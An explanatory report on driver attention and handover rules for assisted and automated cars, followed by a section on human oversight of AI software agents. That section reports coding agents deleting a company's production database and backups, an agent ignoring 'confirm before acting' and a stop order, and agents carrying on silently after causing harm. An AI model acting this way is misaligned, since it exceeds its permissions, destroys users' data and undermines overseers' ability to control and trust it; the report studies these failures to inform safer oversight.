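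Approval across the EU needs the votes of at least 15 states that together have 65% of the population. The 12 countries contain less than a third of the EU's people, so three more small countries would not be enough, although Prior describes Tesla as three votes short. France and Sweden have withheld support over speeding. Germany wants a quick European decision but also objected to speeding and to the name "Full Self-Driving". Under Regulation 171, marketing should already avoid terms that national authorities consider misleading, and RDW has since approved a new name, Tesla Assisted Driving.

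The committee may vote on 15 December, according to ETSC's *Q&A* (2026). RDW explained before it granted the approval that if the proposal fails, the exemption stays valid in the Netherlands and other countries can decide for themselves. If the proposal passes, Traficom says, the European Commission must adapt the general rules to the new technology, which will take about two years, and every manufacturer can then use it. ETSC had pointed out in April that Tesla's system seemed to go beyond even the 02 series. An exemption for one company could therefore settle the question that Norway raised at the UN.

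### The United States

American manufacturers certify their own cars, and the regulator checks them once they are on the road. NHTSA's two-second guideline for glances is a recommendation about in-car devices. No federal standard sets a timetable like the one in Regulation 171, so the NTSB asked NHTSA in 2026 to require better monitoring in new Level 2 cars. State traffic laws apply to the driver, but enforcement depends on someone seeing the lapse. Popa reports that NBC News found 13 citations issued to drivers in California, alongside the 43 videos of Tesla owners asleep or distracted.

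NHTSA's main tool is the defect investigation, which can lead to a recall. In the investigation of Teslas that ran red lights, it matters whether drivers had time to respond, because rules about attention can't help if they didn't. Suppose a car travelling at 50 km/h gives the first sign that it won't stop when it is 20 metres from the line. The driver has 1.4 seconds, and will probably spend part of that wondering whether the car is about to brake. A driver who needs 2.5 seconds to respond would be too late even if they never looked away.

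NHTSA escalated a second investigation in 2026. According to ETSC, the agency is worried that the software does not notice when glare or something else impairs the car's cameras, or does not properly warn the driver. An attentive driver with the sun in their eyes might guess that the cameras are impaired too, but nothing on the screen would confirm it.

RDW says the American and European versions of Tesla's software are not comparable, so neither investigation proves a defect in the cars RDW approved. The same difference weakens Tesla's use of North American mileage to reassure European regulators. The Dutch monthly reports would be better evidence for Europe, especially if RDW published how often drivers received attention warnings and how that changed as owners got used to the system.

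## Rules that let the driver look away

Regulation 171 relies on the driver to catch whatever the car misses. Under conditional automation, or Level 3, the driver may stop watching the road, but the car must detect when it is reaching its limits, alert the driver in time to take over, and stop safely if the driver doesn't respond.

*UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) sets technical requirements for automated lane keeping systems, which steer and control the car's speed on roads that exclude pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between opposing traffic. The original version limited these systems to 60 km/h. Since January 2023 they may run at up to 130 km/h, but above 60 km/h only if the car can also change lanes by itself to reach a safer place to stop.

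While the system is on, the car must handle every situation, including its own failures, and must not cause any reasonably foreseeable and preventable collision. It must also be able to stop behind a stationary vehicle from any speed at which the system runs. The Ford in San Antonio could not do this at 75 mph, and its driver was supposed to brake when it didn't. If a Level 3 car hits a stopped vehicle, the car has failed even if its driver was reading a newspaper.

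### Checking that the driver is available

A Level 3 car must check that the driver could soon be driving again, but not that they are watching the road. If the driver leaves the seat for more than a second or unbuckles the belt, the car must issue a transition demand.

The car must also keep detecting signs that the driver is awake and able to respond, such as a blink, a deliberate head or body movement, or use of a control that only the driver can reach. If it has detected fewer than two kinds of sign in the last 30 seconds, it must warn the driver at once. If the driver still does nothing, the car must issue a transition demand within 15 seconds. Someone reading or watching a film will pass this check easily.

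Suppose a driver falls asleep just after blinking and shifting in the seat. The car may take 30 seconds to detect this and another 15 to issue the demand. It then waits at least 10 more before it begins to stop. In those 55 seconds, a car at 130 km/h covers almost 2 kilometres. Regulation 171 allows only 18 seconds in a Level 2 car. The longer delay is reasonable at Level 3 because the car should be able to cope without the driver in the meantime.

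Repeated naps are a harder problem because a driver who wakes at the warning and moves around passes the check and can doze off again. The availability rules don't limit how often this may happen, although manufacturers must guard against foreseeable misuse.

### From the request to the stop

The car must issue a transition demand in time for a safe handover. For an event it knows about in advance, such as the driver's motorway exit, the demand must come early enough for the car to stop before that point if nobody responds. For an unexpected event, such as roadworks, heavy rain or missing lane markings, and for any failure that affects the system, the demand must come as soon as the car detects the problem.

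| Event | What the car must or may do |
|---|---|
| Transition demand begins | Show a visual signal and add a sound or vibration; keep driving |
| 4 s later, at the latest | Make the warning stronger and include a vibration or similar physical signal |
| 10 s after the demand, at the earliest | Begin a minimal risk manoeuvre if the driver has not taken over |
| Severe failure of the system or the car | May begin the minimal risk manoeuvre at once |
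| Imminent collision | Brake or swerve by itself, without waiting for the driver |

During the minimal risk manoeuvre, the car switches on its hazard lights and normally brakes at no more than 4 metres per second squared. It should stop in the safest place it can reach, which may be the hard shoulder or its own lane. The driver can take over at any point before it stops. Afterwards the system stays off until the driver next starts the car.

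Ten seconds of waiting followed by braking at that rate takes 201 metres at 60 km/h and 524 metres at 130 km/h. A car with a good map can easily ask the driver to take over that far ahead of an exit, but its sensors may not detect an unexpected obstacle at that distance. The car therefore has to deal with the obstacle itself while it waits for the driver, and it may stop for it during the ten seconds.

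The United Nations regulation defines an imminent collision as one that braking at less than 5 metres per second squared cannot prevent. For a car doing 130 km/h, that includes a collision with a stationary obstacle less than about 130 metres, or 3.6 seconds, away. Many people could grab the wheel in that time, but few who had been reading could also work out what to do, so it makes sense that the regulation has the car perform the emergency manoeuvre. The system keeps running afterwards.

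The rules protect the driver least in a severe failure. If the car loses its power supply or its brakes fail, it may no longer be able to meet the regulation's requirements, and then it only has to aim for a safe handover. The regulation treats such failures of the automated system as very rare, but when one occurs the driver may get much less than ten seconds to take over.

When the transition demand begins, the car must suspend any film, game or other activity made available on its built-in screens for the automated drive. This should speed up the driver's response, as it did in experiments, but it doesn't stop the driver from looking at a magazine or a handheld phone.

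During a transition demand, a driver who takes hold of the wheel without braking switches the system off only if the car also confirms that they are attentive, from their gaze at the road or mirrors or from the direction of their head. A driver who grips the wheel while looking at a phone therefore hasn't taken over. The car must also switch off the automation if the driver holds the wheel and brakes, but the regulation doesn't require a separate attention check in that case. Someone who wakes up, grabs the wheel and brakes hard could therefore take control without having looked at anything.

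### Does ten seconds suit the way people respond?

Ten seconds is enough for most drivers who are awake. If takeover times follow the lognormal curve used earlier, with a mean of 3 seconds, about 1 driver in 370 would take longer than that. The magazine readers on real roads averaged 5 seconds, and about 1 in 23 of them would take longer than ten if the standard deviation was again half the mean. The stronger warning after 4 seconds should reduce both shares, since a vibration is hard to ignore.

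If the driver hasn't responded after ten seconds, the car acts by itself. A late response therefore usually leads to an unnecessary stop rather than a crash, which makes the ten-second wait much safer than it would be in a car that simply switched off.

An unnecessary stop is still dangerous on a fast road, as the stationary cars in San Antonio and Philadelphia showed. Stopping in lane is a nuisance in a traffic jam, but at 130 km/h it may cause the kind of crash the rules are meant to prevent. The rules require the car to be able to change lanes, which reduces this risk, but a hard shoulder may be missing or occupied.

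Ten seconds can be too short for a handover that isn't urgent. Drivers in Eriksson and Stanton's study took up to 25.7 seconds to take over when nothing was wrong. The regulation permits a longer wait, and there is no good reason to rush the driver when the exit is known in advance. A manufacturer could give 30 seconds before an exit and keep the ten-second wait for roadworks that the car has only just detected.

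No practical wait is long enough for a driver who has been asleep to recover from sleep inertia. Quick responses can also be a problem, because a driver who looked up and took the wheel after two seconds would pass the car's attention check even if they hadn't noticed an overtaking lorry.

### The 2026 UN rules on automated driving

In June 2026, WP.29 adopted two broader texts, Global Technical Regulation 26 and UN Regulation 185, which cover automated driving in general, including cars that need no fallback user. Regulation 157 remains in place, and GlobalAutoRegs' *FADS task force status report to GRVA* lists it among the rules that UN groups were amending to fit the new ones.

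The forum's vote did not immediately make either text binding on manufacturers everywhere. Under the agreement that covers the global regulation, each signatory is expected to start its own process to adopt all or part of it, and must explain in writing if it decides it can't, according to NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026). Regulation 185 belongs to a different agreement, under which countries recognise one another's approvals. The United Nations (2026) notified governments of the draft on 30 July. The regulation becomes law for the participating countries at the end of January 2027 unless more than a fifth of them object within six months of that notice. Countries that object, or give notice that they won't yet apply it, are not bound. In December 2026 it is still a draft, even though the forum has adopted it.

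Both texts distinguish features that need a fallback user from those that don't. AUTOCRYPT's *The UN GTR for ADS*, a summary by a vehicle-security company, explains that a car with a feature that needs a fallback user must check that this person is ready before it hands over control. If the user is unavailable or doesn't respond, the car must bring itself to a "mitigated risk condition", such as a stop on the hard shoulder.

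The texts set separate tests for whether the user is available to take over and whether they are "suitably engaged" during the handover. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) describes looking at the area that matters for driving as part of being engaged, which also includes touching the steering wheel. The gaze requirement applies to someone who is taking over, so it doesn't require a fallback user to watch the road for the rest of the trip.

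Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and ETSC think that these provisions need work. In proposals for an October 2026 meeting, which GlobalAutoRegs summarises, they asked for several changes:

- The user would have to be in a position to operate the controls and to have responded appropriately to the handover. Touching the wheel would no longer be the test, and looking at any of several relevant areas would count.
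- The car would have to give a stronger warning if the user was not re-engaging, and suspend activities that it had allowed only because it was driving itself.
- The car would reduce its control gradually as the user took over, and could increase it again if the user was driving unsafely.
- If too little time remained for a safe handover, or the user was still not engaged when the time ran out, the car would bring itself to a mitigated risk condition.

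Regulation 157 already requires the stronger warning and the suspended screens, so a car approved under the broader rules might have weaker handover protections than one approved under the narrower, older ones. The gradual handover would be new and may be the most useful change. In the experiments, people who took over promptly sometimes drifted out of their lane afterwards, and a car still helping with the steering could correct them.

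These changes are unlikely to arrive soon. The working group for the second phase holds its first meeting in December 2026 and has until January 2029 to deliver its drafts, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

The new rules also approach safety differently. Japan's representative told WP.29 that they rely more on a manufacturer's safety management, written safety case and monitoring after sale than on strict pass-or-fail tests (GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft*). A manufacturer could then justify 30 seconds for one kind of handover and eight for another. But two approval authorities might accept very different times for the same handover. A guidance document, which WP.29 may adopt in March 2027, should make their decisions more consistent (GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026)).

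The overall standard requires a system to drive at least as well as a "competent and careful human driver", according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems*. When the fallback user is reading, this standard matters more than any rule about warnings, because nobody is watching for errors that the car doesn't detect. Whether a system meets it may be hard to verify. Japan has pointed out that when a single AI model does the whole driving task, people have difficulty seeing how it reaches its decisions or reproducing its mistakes, which makes it harder to prove that the car will detect when it has reached its limits.

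### What German and British law expect of the driver

National law determines what the person inside the car may do and whom the courts can blame. The FIA, which represents motoring clubs as well as motor sport, argues in *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* that responsibility should not pass to the user while the system is driving. Germany and Britain have both moved in that direction, but Germany leaves more responsibility with the driver than Britain does.

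Section 1b of Germany's Road Traffic Act, added in 2017, allows the driver to turn away from the traffic and the controls while an automated system is driving. The driver must remain *wahrnehmungsbereit*, or ready to perceive, and must take over without delay when the system prompts them to, or when they realise, or obvious circumstances should make them realise, that the conditions for using the system no longer hold. The government's notes on the law give other drivers sounding their horns and the car braking hard for no apparent reason as examples of such circumstances.

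The German act doesn't list permitted activities. When BMW announced its Level 3 system, it told German customers they could turn to "other in-vehicle activities" at up to 60 km/h (BMW Group's *Level 3 highly automated driving available in the new BMW 7 Series* (2023)). Under the act, drivers may read or watch a film on the car's screen if they would still notice a request to take over, but they probably may not wear headphones loud enough to drown out the alarm. The act doesn't mention sleep, but it rules sleeping out because someone who is asleep isn't ready to perceive anything.

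Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 defines a user-in-charge as someone who is in a position to control the car but isn't controlling it, because an authorised feature is driving. The user-in-charge cannot be guilty of an offence that arises from the way the car drives, such as speeding or running a red light. Regulators can instead take action against the company responsible for the system. The user-in-charge is still responsible for other matters, including insurance and being fit to drive, so a drunk person cannot legally use a Level 3 car to get home.

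This immunity ends when the user takes control or when the period set by a transition demand runs out. The Act requires that period to be long enough for the user to prepare and take over, and the car must keep driving itself safely until then. A user who never responds loses the immunity, but the car must still deal with that failure safely.

Britain is more specific than Germany about which activities are permitted. The Highway Code, revised in 2022 to prepare for these cars, says people may turn their attention away from the road and watch the car's built-in screen. They must stay in the driving seat and not be so distracted that they couldn't take over. Using a handheld phone remains illegal. The Act has no separate ban on sleeping, but the Law Commissions, whose 2022 report it largely follows, said a user-in-charge should not sleep. A sleeping person would also plainly fail the Highway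 Code's requirement to be able to take over.

Britain and Germany would treat a slow driver differently. Suppose a car gives a driver ten seconds to take over, and the driver spends eight of them finishing an email. In Britain the driver would keep their immunity for those eight seconds, but a German court might decide that they had not taken over without delay.

The British and German rules also differ on obvious faults. The Law Commissions thought it unrealistic to rely on a user-in-charge to respond to anything except a clear transition demand. Germany also requires the driver to respond to obvious faults. This might catch some failures that the car misses, since drivers can notice a burst tyre or blaring horns without watching the road. But the driver may later have to persuade a court that a fault was not obvious to someone lawfully watching a film. The British rule fits the evidence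 better, because people respond fairly reliably to alarms but poorly to faults they have to discover themselves. However, it puts a heavier burden on regulators, who must make sure that the car raises the alarm.

German drivers have used Level 3 cars under their law since 2022. The British immunity has not yet been tested in use. The government said in 2025 that it planned to bring the Act fully into force in the second half of 2027.

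### The disappearing Level 3 car

By the time the UN had adopted its broader rules, almost no new cars on sale in the West offered Level 3. Mercedes-Benz launched Drive Pilot in Germany in 2022 and in the United States in late 2023. It withdrew the system in January 2026, at least temporarily, leaving Americans no such car to buy (Dnistran, *The Only 'Eyes-Off' Driving System For Personal Cars In America Is Dead*). BMW introduced Personal Pilot L3 in March 2024 and removed it from the 7 Series when it revised the car in spring 2026. heise online's *Autonomous Driving* reports that Mercedes-Benz and BMW had been the only makers offering Level 3 in Germany.

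Stellantis, which owns Peugeot, Fiat and Jeep, announced in February 2025 that its system was ready, then shelved it before selling any cars with it. These decisions appear to leave private buyers in Europe and the United States with no new Level 3 car in late 2026. China's industry ministry, by contrast, approved two Level 3 models in December 2025, from Changan and BAIC's Arcfox brand, although only for trials by fleet operators on set roads. In Japan, Honda began leasing an early Level 3 car, the Legend, in 2021, but leased only 100 of them.

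The makers' reasons were commercial. BMW charged €6,000 for a system that worked only on suitable motorways at up to 60 km/h, in practice mostly in traffic jams. Mercedes later raised its limit in Germany to 95 km/h, but S&P Global (2026) reports that conditions and geography still restricted the system's use. Joachim Post, BMW's head of research and development, said in March 2026 that there was not enough demand to make Level 3 profitable, and that BMW would pursue it if a viable business model emerged. electrive's *Following Mercedes, BMW also abandons Level 3 automated driving* (2026) describes both companies weighing the technology's high cost against the few situations in which owners can use it.

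When the car takes over responsibility for watching the road, its maker has to pay for backup systems, test many unusual situations and accept more legal risk (凤凰网, *三大车企巨头集体撤退！L3自动驾驶要凉*, 2026). A Level 2 system leaves that job to the driver and works on many more roads. Manufacturers can also sell it by subscription and improve it with software updates.

From January 2023, UN rules allowed these cars to drive themselves at up to 130 km/h, but no maker in Europe got beyond 95 km/h. The difficulty was building a car that could drive safely at higher speeds while the driver looked away, at a price people would pay.

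Both German companies have turned to more capable Level 2 systems. In November 2026, Mercedes announced hands-free driving at up to 130 km/h on motorways, planned for Germany at the end of the year and the United States during 2027 (Ashby, 2026, *Mercedes-Benz announces hands-free driving for Germany and the US*). The car can start lane changes by itself, but the driver must always be ready to take over, whereas Mercedes drivers could once read in traffic jams at up to 60 km/h.

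### Should carmakers skip Level 3?

Critics of Level 3 think carmakers should go straight from Level 2 systems, which a driver supervises, to cars that never need a driver to take over. Google's self-driving project, which became Waymo, reached this view early. John Krafcik, then Waymo's chief executive, said in 2017 that the company had stopped developing a motorway system that relied on handovers after it filmed employees napping, putting on make-up and using their phones during tests in 2013. It decided that people who had lost track of the road could not safely take over. However, those employees were supposed to be watching the road, so their behaviour is at least as strong an argument against Level 2.

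Bainbridge's objection to sudden takeovers applies more directly at Level 3, since a fallback user may have been ignoring the road for an hour. The user also has to relax without falling asleep, which is difficult on a long, dull journey.

Level 3 also has a logical problem. A car that can deal with any sudden danger, keep driving for ten seconds after it reaches its limits and then stop somewhere safe hardly needs a fallback user for safety, and if the car can't do those things, the person in the driving seat should not be reading. On this view, Level 3 is either an unfinished Level 4 system or a Level 2 system sold with a dangerous promise that the driver can look away. TechInsights' *BMW's L3 Retreat* (2026) makes the milder criticism that BMW had "managed rather than solved" the handover problem.

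The logical argument overlooks that the fallback user is mainly there to take over when the system reaches its limits. When a traffic jam clears, a system limited to 60 km/h has to hand over to a driver or hold up the traffic behind it. A Level 4 car with the same limit would have the same problem, unless it could park first. Handovers are unavoidable in any car that drives only part of a journey. Designers can make them safer by planning them well in advance and never depending on the human to prevent a crash. Regulation 157 already requires much of this.

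The makers have not conceded that handovers are unsafe. When BMW launched its system, it said Level 3 "helps improve both comfort and safety" (BMW Group), and Post objected in 2026 to the economics. But BMW's safety claim is hard to test, because so few people bought or regularly used these systems that even an accident-free record would prove little.

Mercedes has moved partway towards the critics' position. It is preparing a version of the S-Class for use as a Level 4 robotaxi, which would avoid the Level 3 handover, according to Autoblog's *BMW 7 Series Drops ‘Eyes-Off’ Driving as Mercedes Builds S-Class Robotaxi* (2026). But fully autonomous cars will not arrive before 2030, according to Auto24's *Mercedes-Benz раптово відмовився від просунутого автопілота у нових авто в США*. Until then, most Mercedes buyers will get a better Level 2 system in place of Level 3.

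That exchange may make drivers less safe, since Level 2 depends on people watching for rare failures. The case for Level 3 is strongest in slow, dense traffic. It is weaker at 130 km/h, because the car can end up stopped on a fast road if the fallback user doesn't respond to a request to take over. Longer drives also give that user more time to fall asleep.

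## People who supervise software agents

A Level 3 car has to keep moving while it waits for its fallback user, and even stopping can be dangerous. A software agent can usually pause at any point in its work. If a coding agent asks to delete a folder while its user is at lunch, the folder stays where it is until the user returns and decides.

An agent that doesn't ask first can publish a password or wipe a disk before anyone has read the command. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, cites an international scientific assessment that found agent failures distinctively risky because people have fewer opportunities to intervene.

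### Which parts of the timing condition still apply

For a car, takeover time and correction time must together fit within the time budget. At an approval gate, the agent waits until the reviewer answers, so this condition always holds. The outcome then depends on what share of the harmful actions the reviewer recognises. If an agent proposes 1,000 actions, ten of them harmful, and the reviewer recognises 80% of the harmful ones, two get through.

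Without a gate, the condition applies in full, and the overseer often can't meet it.

| Quantity | Agent waiting at a gate | Agent running without approval |
|---|---|---|
| Time budget | Unlimited, if the work can wait | Often seconds, but longer if someone can undo the action |
| Takeover time | Affects only the delay | Decisive, and includes noticing the problem unprompted |
| Longest safe look away | Unlimited | Time budget minus response time, which may be less than nothing |
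| Share of bad actions recognised | Decides the outcome | Matters only if the overseer looks in time |

Gates also make it safer for one person to run several agents, because an agent, unlike a drone, does no harm while it waits in a queue.

A gate is part of the software around the agent, and it holds back an action until the user answers. Telling the agent to ask first does not create a gate, because the agent may not follow the instruction. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) describes a safety researcher who told an agent to "confirm before acting". The agent began deleting messages from her inbox anyway and did not stop when she told it to.

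### Damage within seconds

In April 2026, a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a start-up that makes software for car rental businesses. Its founder, Jer Crane, described the incident the next day in a post on X as lifeof_jer, titled *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. He wrote that the agent, Cursor running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, wiped the database and its backups in 9 seconds with a single call to Railway, the company that hosted them.

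Nine seconds is close to the minimum of ten that a Level 3 car must wait for its driver, but the car sounds an alarm, and nothing in Crane's account suggests that anyone at PocketOS got one. Someone would have had to be watching already, understand the call and know how to stop it. The agent needed only one call, so there may have been nothing left to stop once it had sent it. Requiring human approval before that call would have let PocketOS review it without a time limit.

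Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reports that the outage lasted about 30 hours. PocketOS eventually got its data back, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Claude-Powered AI Agent Deletes Production Database in 9 Seconds*, so the permanent damage was the lost day of business, which halted some of its customers' operations. Crane blamed failures at both vendors and had an interest in doing so, but the timing doesn't depend on who was at fault.

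When damage happens more slowly, an overseer can still prevent some of it. TechRadar's *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds* reports an allegation that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, deleted the files. At that rate, a user who stopped the deletion after ten seconds would have lost about 4,700 of the 48,000 files.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) collects 290 public reports of coding agents misusing their access to files, dating from February 2024 to March 2026. Of these, 158 described confirmed harm, 49 demonstrated an attack, and the rest described a weakness that had not yet caused harm. In 40% of the harmful cases with a known outcome, nobody could fully recover the data or secrets involved. In 68% of the cases where the agent's reaction was known, it carried on as if nothing had gone wrong.

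Problems with user review contributed to 105 of the 290 reports. In 80 of them, the user had set the agent to run without asking. In 31, the agent asked, but the user could not tell from the request what would happen (a few reports involved both). For example, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it runs whatever that script contains. A user could give such a request their full attention and still make the wrong decision.

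Like crash files, these reports can't be used to calculate an incident rate. Nobody knows how many uneventful sessions also ran on automatic approval, so the 80 cases are weak evidence of how much more dangerous automatic approval is.

Zhong and colleagues lengthen the time budget with a file system that stores an agent's changes separately until the user accepts them, and asks the user only about sensitive access, such as reading a password file. They tested it on 11 tasks with hidden destructive side effects. In eight, the agent noticed the damage and undid it. In the other three, the user could still reject the changes. On 112 routine tasks, the system interrupted users less often without lowering the success rate. The file system would not have saved PocketOS, whose database was on another company's servers, and it can't undo the leak of a password.

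### How well people review requests

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of the requests they get from Claude Code. The company calls this a sign of reflexive clicking, but the figure alone can't show that, because a perfect reviewer would also approve 97% of the commands if 97% were harmless and useful. It is more telling that users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents before starting work. They seem willing to push back when they have something substantial to read, although a plan also gives them more to disagree with.

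Anthropic tested people's attention by planting dangerous commands. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid testers, who knew only that they were in a coding study. Once in each session, the vendor replaced a permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Testers refused about 17% of the commands planted early in a session, but about 5% of those planted after 50 or more requests.

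An automated check, in which a second AI system examines each action, blocked 937 (89%) of the same 1,053 commands. It let through only six that a tester had refused, so requiring approval from both would have raised the number blocked only to 943.

The testers had less reason to be careful than most users because they were working in a test environment, with none of their own projects at risk. Anthropic was also making the case for its own feature. Even so, real users could catch dangerous commands at three times the testers' rate of 13.6% and still miss most of them.

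People did considerably better in Yan's experiment, in which 113 people with no software background supervised a simulated assistant for a day of emails, travel and shopping. The assistant proposed 18 actions, of which 11 were necessary for its tasks and 7 went beyond them, such as buying a $25 lounge pass or reading private messages. The 34 people who had to approve every action blocked about 60% of those 7.

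Some of those approvals were probably deliberate. Thirty of the 34 let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, which nobody had asked for but many people would welcome. Without that call, the approval rate falls to 32%. Yan's participants also had advantages over Anthropic's testers, because they read each action in plain language and more than a third of the actions were out of bounds. Anthropic's testers had to catch a single bad command among dozens of ordinary ones, and people are worse at detecting rare signals.

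Developers who carefully review an agent's code may still approve its actions without a close look. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code an agent wrote, 61% also said they often approved at least one type of action without a close look. The figure was 67% among the other developers, a difference that could be due to chance. This is a gap in oversight because reading the finished code won't reveal that an agent read a password file while writing it.

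Developers who knew about the risks weren't more careful either. Of those who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of the others. Heavy users may hear about more problems and also approve more requests, but the gap remained after Wu and colleagues controlled for how often and how long people had used agents. Developers of safety-critical systems also reported more approvals without close review than other developers did, for six of the seven types of action. However, people who read the exact lines an agent had changed were less likely to approve destructive commands or access to secrets without close review.

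### Do reviewers relax with experience?

Developers also review an agent's finished work, which the agent submits as a pull request, a set of proposed changes that a project's maintainers can accept or reject. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) studied 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten pull requests from agents on GitHub, a site where developers share code. Over about seven months, these people submitted 11,429 reviews, in which they approved the code, requested changes or only commented.

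| | Earliest reviews | Latest reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Approved the code | 27.9% | 42.4% |
| Requested changes | 11.2% | 5.6% |
| Comments on particular lines, per review | 1.01 | 0.79 |
| Words of comment per review | 18.6 | 13.5 |
| Median delay before the review | 3.9 hours | 13.5 hours |

The delay row compares the earlier and later halves of each person's reviews, and the other rows compare the first and last tenths. 52% of reviewers became more approving, 28% became less approving and 20% stayed the same.

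The longer delay is measured from the moment the agent submitted the code, so it includes the time the request waited for someone to open it and doesn't necessarily mean that people were reading more carefully. Yu and colleagues think that reviewers had growing backlogs and spent less time on each request once they got to it. They call this habituation, meaning that people stop looking closely at something they have approved many times.

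The obvious rival explanation is that the code got better. All the main agents received updates in 2025, and a reviewer who approves more of a better product is doing the job properly. Yu and colleagues ran several checks on this:

- **Experience or date.** If better code were the cause, approvals should rise with the calendar, for new reviewers as much as for old hands. In models fitted to 343 reviewers, approvals rose with the number of reviews a person had done and hardly at all with the date. This is the best evidence against the rival explanation. However, everyone's experience grows as the months pass, so the two are hard to separate. Experienced reviewers may also have learned to give agents clearer instructions and so received better code.
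- **Size.** Later pull requests were no smaller than earlier ones, so they were probably not simpler. They could still have contained fewer mistakes.
- **Code written by people.** In the same projects, approval of human-written code fell from 37.8% in January to 29.1% in June, while approval of agents' code rose from 30.7% in January to 41.7% in July. Reviewers were therefore not becoming more lenient about everything. But this is also what one would expect if agents were improving.
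- **Fewer comments.** The reviewers whose approvals rose most also cut their comments most. Yu and colleagues read this as less inspection, but good code gives a reviewer less to comment on.

Yu and colleagues acknowledge that they did not directly measure the code's quality. Their study is good evidence that reviewers became more approving, but it only suggests that they became less careful. Tracking how often the approved changes later needed repair would help show whether they did.

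Anthropic's test is more informative on this point, because the planted commands were dangerous whenever they appeared, and people still caught fewer of them after many requests. That comparison also has a weakness, because the testers who got through more than 50 requests may have been hasty from the start.

### How users ration their attention

Few users try to check everything. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115. Some set limits in advance, some followed the agent as it worked, and others reviewed the result afterwards. How closely they looked depended on the importance of the task, the consequences of the action, their trust in the agent and how rushed they were. The first two are good reasons to check more or less closely, but being rushed is not, because it doesn't reduce the damage a command can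 do.

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) reports similar accounts from another set of interviews, with 12 regular users of AI. One said, "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless." Some deliberately let their attention lapse on work that didn't matter much. Others noticed the lapse only afterwards, including one who began checking again after an AI system cited an article that didn't exist.

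Records from Claude Code show the same shift on a larger scale. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that people with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any approvals in about 20% of them. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Over the same span of experience, users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5% for newcomers. (A turn is one stretch of work, from when the agent starts until it stops.)

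Anthropic takes the interruptions as a sign that experienced users switch from approving each step to watching the agent and stepping in. That is plausible, but people who approve every step can correct the agent by refusing, so they have less need to interrupt. The data also leave out mistakes that nobody interrupted. The most common reason for interrupting, at 32%, was to supply missing technical information or corrections. Another 17% of interruptions happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. People who interrupt for these reasons are evidently paying some attention, but not necessarily to safety.

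An overseer can realistically watch an agent throughout a typical turn, which lasts about 45 seconds. But by early 2026, about one turn in a thousand lasted more than 45 minutes, which is longer than people can usually watch for rare events without their performance declining.

Rationing attention works only if people can tell when to look closely. Dissanayake and colleagues tested whether they can by having 36 people each complete six short programming tasks with a coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code passed all the supplied checks but had a silent defect. In one, a billing program ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Testing a charge and an equal refund would have exposed the fault, because the balance should have been zero. The instructions warned participants that the checks covered only basic functions, and participants decided for themselves when a task was finished.

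The people supervising the agents fixed the silent defect in only 28 of 71 cases. In 79% of the cases they missed, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. In 65 of the 71 cases they did something beyond running the supplied checks, but often they only reran an example or asked the agent to check its own work. In 35 cases they produced evidence that could have revealed the defect, and in five of those they didn't realise what it meant.

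The participants who caught a defect spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the task, compared with 5.8 minutes for those who missed it. Some of the extra time went on fixing the defect, so five more minutes might not have been enough for the others. Skill also mattered, with self-described beginners fixing 17% of the defects and advanced programmers fixing 57%.

A visible failure made people more careful, though perhaps not for long. When the silent defect came straight after a task in which the checks had failed, participants fixed 12 of 24. When a faultless task came between them, they fixed 1 of 11. The second group had only six people, so the difference could easily be due to chance. Participants also improved from 28% in the first round to 51% in the second, after seeing which of their first solutions had been wrong. Practice may explain part of the improvement, but feedback on missed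 faults is also what makes inserted test signals useful in baggage screening.

Supervising agents is tiring even for people who like them. Half of the developers in Wu and colleagues' survey said agents had reduced their workload and also rated at least five of ten supervision activities as very or extremely demanding. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls it approval fatigue when people face so many requests that they stop paying close attention to them.

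### When more review makes an agent less safe

If reviewers tire, sending them more requests could do harm. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, works this out with a mathematical model. An automated guard gives each of an agent's actions a risk score. Actions below a threshold run at once, and the rest go to a human reviewer. The reviewer catches every dangerous action until they reach their capacity. After that, each further review lowers their chance of catching one by two percentage points, until it reaches 20%:

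chance of catching a dangerous action = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, reviews so far − capacity))

Suppose an agent proposes 100 actions, ten of them dangerous, and the reviewer has capacity for 25. The guard tends to give dangerous actions high scores, but it isn't perfect. The dangerous actions that reach the reviewer are spread evenly through the queue.

| Actions sent to the reviewer | Dangerous ones among them | Dangerous ones that run unreviewed | Dangerous ones the reviewer approves | Total that get through |
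|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 5.0 |
| 40 | 9 | 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 10 | 0 | 4.4 | 4.4 |

Sending the reviewer all 100 actions lets through about three times as many dangerous ones as sending 40. The additional 60 requests contain only one more dangerous action, but they tire the reviewer so much that he or she misses several others.

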